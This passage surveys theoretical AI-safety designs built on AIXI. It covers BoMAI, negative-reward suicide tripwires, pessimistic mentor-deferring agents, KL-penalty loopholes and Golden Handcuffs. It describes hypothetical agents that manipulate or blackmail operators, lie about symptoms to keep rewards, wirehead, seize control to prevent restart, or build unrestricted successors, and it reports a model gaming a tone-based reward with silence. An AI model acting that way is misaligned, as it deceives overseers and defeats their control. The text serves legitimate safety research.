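The safety theorem adds the assumption about memory. For any $\delta > 0$, a small enough $\beta$ ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, there is an episode after which the agent always plans with a benign world model. The proof works because the agent's chosen model eventually becomes accurate and, with a harsh enough penalty, eventually uses no more memory than the true model. By assumption, only a benign model can do both.

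A smaller $\beta$ also lowers the starting weight of the true model, which needs memory to represent a room with a person in it. The bound on exploration is $\eta$ times the initial uncertainty, divided by the starting weight of the true combination of world and mentor. If that weight is $2^{-100}$, dividing by it makes the bound about $10^{30}$ times larger. A designer who wants a smaller $\delta$ may therefore have to wait much longer for the agent to learn.

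### Objections to BoMAI

The theorems do not establish when the first safe episode occurs, and an irreversible action as early as the third episode could make a guarantee about the limit useless. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about the early episodes. They expect the agent to learn quickly, especially in episodes run by the mentor, that opening the door ends its rewards. They expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This order of learning seems likely, but it does not follow from the theorems.

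Cohen had posted a draft titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* for discussion in early 2019 and paid prizes for good objections. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued there that safety in the limit is easier to prove than it looks if nothing irreversible can happen first. Each time a wrong model leads the agent to tamper with its memory, the model's prediction differs from the true one and the model loses weight, so this can happen only finitely often. Cohen answered that such a proof relies on the agent trying unsafe policies, while the aim was for the agent to make correct predictions about those policies without trying them.

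Wei Dai, a computer engineer, won the biggest prize, 120 dollars, for pointing out that a short program could simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve and learn to predict the operator. These beings could predict accurately for a long time and then mislead the agent when they chose to. The draft had a different prior from the published design. Whether the memory penalty excludes such programs probably depends on how much of the simulation they can run between episodes, when memory is free.

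A second group of objections concerns the operator. BoMAI is rewarded for a convincing answer, which needs to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Dai asked whether the agent would hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could, and Cohen agreed that it would. The draft had called the agent "benign", while the later title calls it only "unambitious". The agent has no reason to aim for effects outside the room, but an operator who comes to believe something harmful inside will still believe it after leaving.

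Cohen and colleagues reply that deception of this kind is not catastrophic, so people can experiment until they find a way round it. If a proposal is faulty, the team, now better informed, can ask for another and use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the new one. But the agent would also choose that argument to persuade them, so the team may need to hear a reply to it, and then a reply to the reply. Blackmail worries Cohen and colleagues more. The agent might threaten damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the damage afterwards. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing. This defence depends on the operator recognising the threat, so it fails if he unknowingly carries out a harmful plan.

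The room also limits what the agent can be used for. If someone asks whether their symptoms need emergency treatment and the true answer is yes, the agent will say no, because a yes would make the operator leave the room and end the rewards. Dai gave this example, and Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks the operator can judge without leaving. Christiano worried mainly that someone whose adviser gives answers that merely look good would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

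Two variants keep the same room but are designed to produce better answers. In one, two agents argue opposite sides of a question before the operator, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent's text is supposed to improve the operator's forecasts. The operator reads the text and gives a probability for some event. The agent aims for a high expected score, where the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. For an event with a true probability of 0.9, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of −0.33 and a forecast of 0.5 has −0.69, so the agent can raise its expected score by informing the operator. Cohen noticed a drawback in an earlier version of this idea. An agent asked how to cure cancer might teach the operator economics instead, if that did more for his forecasts.

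### Death as missing probability

A different proposal leaves the agent free to plan over a long future but makes it prefer not to have one. It starts from the probability missing from AIXI's forecasts when programs stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

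$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{o_t r_t} \nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

If a model assigns a total probability of 0.7 to all possible next inputs, the remaining 0.3 is the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no further input and never acts again. Martin and colleagues prove that a value-maximising agent, even one with no concept of death, treats death exactly like entering a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever.

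Zero can be the worst possible outcome or the best, depending on the scale of the rewards. Take an informed agent, one that already knows the true world. It can either work for ten more cycles at 0.6 per cycle or take an action that kills it at once. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that the scale runs from −1 to 0 and each cycle of work pays −0.4:

| Option | Rewards in [0, 1] | Rewards in [−1, 0] |
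|---|---|---|
| Work for ten cycles | 6 | −4 |
| Die now | 0 | 0 |

Shifting all rewards by the same amount normally makes no difference to an agent's choices, but it matters here because a dead agent receives no rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an informed agent with non-negative rewards avoids certain death whenever some other action is worth more than zero. With strictly negative rewards, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. On a negative scale with a maximum of 0, an agent that had seized its reward channel and set it to give the maximum reward would receive 0 per cycle, which is no better than death. Any risk of losing control would then make death preferable.

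AIXI does not know the true world, so it has to estimate its chance of dying. Suppose the world kills the agent with probability 0.1 in each cycle, and compare the true model with a safe one that is identical except that the agent never dies. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the true model's weight relative to the safe one by 0.9, so after 50 cycles the ratio is about half a per cent of its original value. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the true model over the safe one, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero on the course it actually follows, however dangerous that course is. It may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, because it gathers no evidence of surviving actions it never takes.

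### Negative rewards as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. While the agent cannot destroy itself, it works as usual, since −0.1 is better than −0.9. Once it becomes capable enough to end its own existence, it does so, ideally before it makes itself more intelligent. A tripwire is usually a rule that shuts an AI down if it crosses some line, and a clever enough agent may find a way round the rule. With negative rewards, nobody has to define the line in advance. Martin and colleagues warn, however, that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a safe way to die is a considerable design problem. The theorem also covers only the informed agent. AIXI with negative rewards would have to learn what kills it, and each attempt it survived would make it less confident that the method works.

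Hutter has since presented the idea in a talk as "ASI Safety via suicide". In the online discussion *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter's ASI Safety via suicide?*, a commenter who had not watched the whole talk, and does not claim to be a safety researcher, objects that such an agent might still seek power. The commenter reasons that people built the agent to do a job and may restart it after it shuts down, so it could be safer for the agent to overpower them first.

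The objection is serious. Suppose the agent loses 0.4 units of utility for each cycle it exists. If it switches itself off now, there is a 5 per cent chance that the operators will restore it and keep it running for 10,000 cycles, which gives an expected loss of 200. If it first takes 100 cycles to gain enough control to make its shutdown permanent, it loses only 40. The agent prefers to switch itself off immediately only if the chance of being restored is below 1 per cent. Developers would need to convince it that they will not restart it, but they will be tempted to restart a machine that shuts down when it becomes most capable. The commenter also asks whether such agents could compete with leading commercial systems, and points out that a harmless machine does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.

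### Missing probability as ignorance

The proposal depends on interpreting the missing probability as death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide. A program that stops making predictions may simply leave what comes next unspecified. On their alternative reading, the missing probability represents ignorance, and the agent considers every way of distributing it over possible futures. They study an agent that uses the Choquet integral to value each policy under the least favourable distribution.

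If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give the same values, because the worst future pays nothing and so does death. They come apart on other scales. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1 and a risky action pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards in successive cycles count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth

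$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18 + \dots\right) = \tfrac23,$$

so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the worst reward that could follow is 1, since the example has no lower one. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk.

With rewards between −1 and 0, the change removes the incentive to shut down. The worst future now gives a reward of −1 per cycle, so in the earlier example the fatal action is worth −10 over ten cycles while working is worth −4, and the agent keeps working. Wyeth and Hutter also find that their reading has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate the pessimistic value from below for suitable utility functions. In general, a program cannot do this for the death reading with negative rewards.

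They do not think ignorance by itself justifies pessimism, and they leave open whether the forecasts can be rescaled in a principled way to add up to one. Rescaling would leave no missing probability for the agent to seek. Designers could still add an explicit death state with a reward of 0, but they would have to specify what counts as death, and the tripwire was attractive mainly because nobody needed to specify anything.

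## Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

BoMAI's sealed room keeps its experiments from affecting the outside world. An agent without such a room must learn which actions are dangerous without trying them. Much reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption. They studied asymptotically optimal agents, which in every computable world come to do as well as any policy could from the position they have reached. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore only has to do as well as is possible from inside it. They proved that if no policy in the true world comes close to earning the maximum reward for ever, then with probability 1 every conceivable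 event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

The proof relies on the fact that past experience can never rule out a reward from the next attempt. Suppose the agent has pressed a button five times and gained nothing. In some computable world, identical to the true one so far, the sixth press brings the maximum reward for ever. An agent that never presses again would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to every later press, and to every other course of action the agent has repeated chances to try. If one of them carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.00004.

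The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, if the date ever comes. A simplified AIXI initially assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming, and finds an early attempt at the second action worthwhile. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, that probability rises to 102/103, and no later attempt is worth giving up the safe reward. The agent may miss a lot of reward this way, but Cohen and colleagues think the behaviour is reasonable.

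Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, as BoMAI does, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. They prefer a mentor who demonstrates actions over a supervisor who vetoes them, since people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and a supervisor might not recognise the danger when a machine began one. But Mentee still maximises expected reward whenever it acts for itself, so it could take a gamble that its mentor never would.

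### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, changed how the agent chooses its own actions. The designer sets a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and in each cycle the agent goes through these steps:

1. It ranks its world models by posterior weight.
2. It keeps the most probable models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$.
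3. It finds the lowest value each policy has under any model in the set, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest:

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^{\pi}(h_{<t}).$$

4. It draws one world model and one guess at the mentor's policy at random, according to their posterior weights, and works out the value $X$ of following that mentor in that world. Let $Y$ be the worst-case value from step 3 and $Z$ a random positive number, for instance between 0 and 2. The mentor chooses the action if $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

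For example, suppose a robot carries post between two buildings, either by road or across a frozen pond. It has three world models, and the values lie between 0 and 1.

| World model | Posterior weight | Value of road | Value of pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick, clear ice | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Thick ice under snow | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Thin ice | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected value crosses the pond, which is worth 0.84 on average against 0.58 for the road. With $\beta = 0.9$, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models, whose weights add up to 0.97. The worst case under these models is 0.5 by road and 0.7 over the pond, so the pessimistic agent also crosses. With $\beta = 0.98$, it must keep all three models. The pond's worst case then falls to 0, and the agent takes the road.

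The robot may still learn that the pond is safe. Suppose that in step 4 it draws the clear-ice model and a mentor who would cross. Then $X$ is 0.9 and $Y$ is 0.5, so if $Z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the robot hands over to the mentor with probability 0.2. If the mentor crosses and the ice holds, the thin-ice model loses its weight.

### What the agent guarantees

Like BoMAI's theorems, these assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the candidates. They also assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, the pessimistic policy has a performance guarantee like BoMAI's, in that with probability 1 its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The probability of asking the mentor also goes to zero. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because all the models in the set eventually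 predict the results of the agent's usual behaviour correctly, so the worst case for that behaviour is close to the real one. Both results are asymptotic and don't specify how long convergence takes.

The safety theorem covers the agent's whole life. Let $E$ be an event that has not happened yet, such as the release of a toxin. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by an action of its own. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world model, and $c_E$ compares it with a model of doom, which is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. While $E$ has not happened, the two models make the same predictions, so experience cannot change the ratio of their weights. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the doom model in the set, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value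 of 0. The agent does something else or asks the mentor.

Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is or why it would be bad. $E$ only has to be an event that a program could detect within the computing limits that define the set of world models. Otherwise, the set might not contain the doom model. A corollary for imitation is that if a program can check within those limits which actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1.

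Cohen and Hutter also argue that pessimism discourages wireheading. The parcel machine tried typing its own reward because the number model, though improbable, predicted such a large reward for doing so. A pessimistic machine uses the task model to judge that attempt. Under that model typing earns nothing and wastes a day, so the machine goes on sorting parcels. This works as long as the task model is in the set. If the weights were reversed, making the number model 1,024 times as probable as the task model, a machine with $\beta = 0.999$ would keep only the number model and take over the terminal. Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal and do not claim to settle the matter. They add that, in the spirit of pessimism, one should give worrying arguments more credence than reassuring ones.

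### The price of caution

The formula for the safety theorem may require $\beta$ to be very close to 1. Suppose the doom model needs ten more bits than the true model, so that $c_E$ is 1/1024, and the true model has weight 1/10 after a long training period in which the mentor chose every action. Then $\beta$ must be just above 0.999999 to push the bound on the risk below 1 per cent. If there were no training period and the true model had a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, $1-\beta$ would have to be about $10^{-35}$.

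This weakens the case that the agent would be useful. Cohen and Hutter expect it to outdo a human mentor because people often miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real given what they have seen. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. An agent that requires 99.9999 per cent would find far fewer patterns it could use, and its worst case would more often be zero for every action. The agent also has a doom model for the first cure of a disease, just as it has one for the first release of a toxin.

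The guarantee also depends on the mentor, who may be a safe guide in everyday circumstances but not in circumstances that the agent has created. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin in each cycle to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that, whatever $\beta$ is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it does more than copy the mentor. Let $E$ be the moment when an observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased. With the mentor alone, $E$ would probably never happen. With the agent in charge, $E$ is certain to happen, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly not take the final step itself. Instead, its choices bring the observer close to 99 per cent, and an ordinary toss by the mentor then causes $E$.

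The assumption that the set of models contains the true one is more plausible if the set is very large. Cohen and Hutter suggest using all the world models that a program can approximate, but no computer could then calculate the posterior. Using a smaller set makes the agent practical only by giving up the assumption that all the theorems depend on.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models have used a cheaper safeguard with a similar purpose. They first train a network to predict human text, then train it further by reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original network. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

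$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\rho$ the original one. If $\rho$ gives some behaviour a probability of 1/1000 and $\pi$ always shows it, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 units, called nats. If $\rho$ gives it probability 0, the divergence is infinite. Staying close to a trusted person's policy would therefore rule out anything that person would never do.

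The original network is only an imitation of such people, however, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this can make the safeguard very weak. An ideal Bayesian imitator has to leave some probability for actions it cannot rule out. Take any model of the person, and add the instruction "after the first occurrence of $E$, maximise reward". If $E$ has never occurred, the altered model fits the data as well as the original and is only slightly longer. The imitator must give such models some weight, so an agent can wait for $E$ and then switch to maximising reward at a modest cost in divergence. For any value $v$ below the best attainable, some policy achieves more than $v$ with

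$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \le K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d \ \text{ bits}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the imitator, $U$ the utility function, $\xi(h)$ the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and $d$ a small constant. Like the doom model, the proof relies on an untested possibility, but this one helps the agent misbehave.

More training data hardly helps, because it can only remove simple events from the set of those that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

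They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model that is weak by the standards of 2026. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher earned reward when a second program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The teacher's total divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its allowed divergence in the first few turns. By then silence was an established pattern, which the original model readily continued. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it fell silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, judging pairs of transcripts, preferred the original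 model to the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the trained model had probably moved further from people than from the imitation of people. The experiment tests only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but not because it maximises reward. Under the theorem, an ideal imitator has a general tendency to favour reward-maximising plans, but nobody has shown that a language model has this tendency. The result also shows that a limit on divergence per token can mislead, because in longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat teacher was silent a larger share of the time even though its average divergence per token was lower.

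To fix this, Cohen and colleagues make the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still plausible model of the person. If one model gives left and right probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.5 each, the imitator assigns 0.5 and 0.3 and asks for help with the remaining 0.2. When the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so a policy close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. The probability of asking falls toward zero, since the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. Cohen and colleagues sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They have no practical way to compute it, and they expect it to yield decent superhuman performance but not to get the most out of a superhuman system.

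### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar caution from an agent that maximises ordinary expected value. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. An agent used to good rewards then has little to gain from novelty and a great deal to lose. If it gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ for ever from now on, the value of its best policy is at most

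$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,p.$$

A mentor takes over for the next step whenever the agent's estimate of its best value is $-1$ or lower. With $L = 1{,}999$, a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent ruin is enough for the mentor to take over.

Familiar situations rarely reach this threshold, because every uneventful step counts against models that predicted a loss. But when a simple event happens for the first time, a short program can single out that moment, and models that predict disaster only from then on have kept their weight. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, the agent's own policy never triggers $E$ before a mentor has done so. $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the event. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one has no term for the complexity of the true world and does not allow a small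 probability of failure.

The expected number of steps at which the threshold calls in a mentor, over the agent's whole life, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w_\mu$ the prior weight of the true world. The bound is finite but can be large. With $L = 1{,}999$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, it comes to about 14 million. Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the $L$ needed for safety, and with it this bound.

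The agent also hands control to a mentor at random in order to learn. At step $t$ it starts a stretch of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. Leaving aside mentors it almost never consults, the agent comes close to or exceeds the best of its mentors on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. The 2020 agent had no such rate of learning, though this rate is slow. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the formulas imply that mentors still choose about 70 per cent of the actions around the millionth step, and about 4 per cent around the trillionth.

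Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is uncomputable and that, because it treats good and bad novelties alike, it might never achieve a result that requires superhuman performance. They also worry that the agent could build a successor without the same restrictions. A mentor who took over the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor.

### From AIXI to language-model agents

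Ebtekar is the founding research scientist at AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit. Wyeth, its founder, announced it in July 2026. Hutter is its research director, and the three are its core members. AIXI Labs wants to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could be catastrophic, partly by training deliberately misaligned models. It also plans to build safer agents out of language models, starting from Cohen's conservative variants of AIXI, and to persuade the leading laboratories to adopt them. Its founders expect this plan to succeed only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. Even if the plan fails, they see other uses for the prototypes, since attacking their own safeguards could expose subtler faults.

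In the comments on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth explains why these designs aim at control. A theorem about AIXI will hold for a real system at best in the limit, and only up to constant factors. Errors of that size would probably spoil an attempt to give a machine exactly the right values. A system that does limited damage while it keeps asking what people want can tolerate more error. That seems right, but constants matter for control too. In the Golden Handcuffs theorem, $C$ is in an exponent, so underestimating it by ten bits would make $L$ too small by a factor of 1,024.

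Engineers would also need a substitute for the set of plausible world models. Wyeth suggests training systems to detect situations unlike their training data, perhaps by combining several expert models. Cohen and colleagues had considered such an ensemble for the pessimistic imitator, but they were reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. Several networks trained on the same data could all be confidently wrong about the same new situation, in which case the agent would not ask for help.

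The commenter who argued that developers use reward as a signal also doubts that practical systems are on their way to becoming AIXI. The commenter accepts that one can define a series of agents that converges on AIXI, but sees little reason to think that popular training methods produce one. AIXI Labs itself lists open questions about how limited computing power affects a system's preference for simple hypotheses, and how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve. Someone replying in the same discussion goes further than the announcement and calls language models the best known approximation to AIXI. As a more demanding test, the first commenter proposes exhibiting a series of agents that get steadily better at working out what people want until one of them, like AIXI, stops responding to what the reward was meant to convey.
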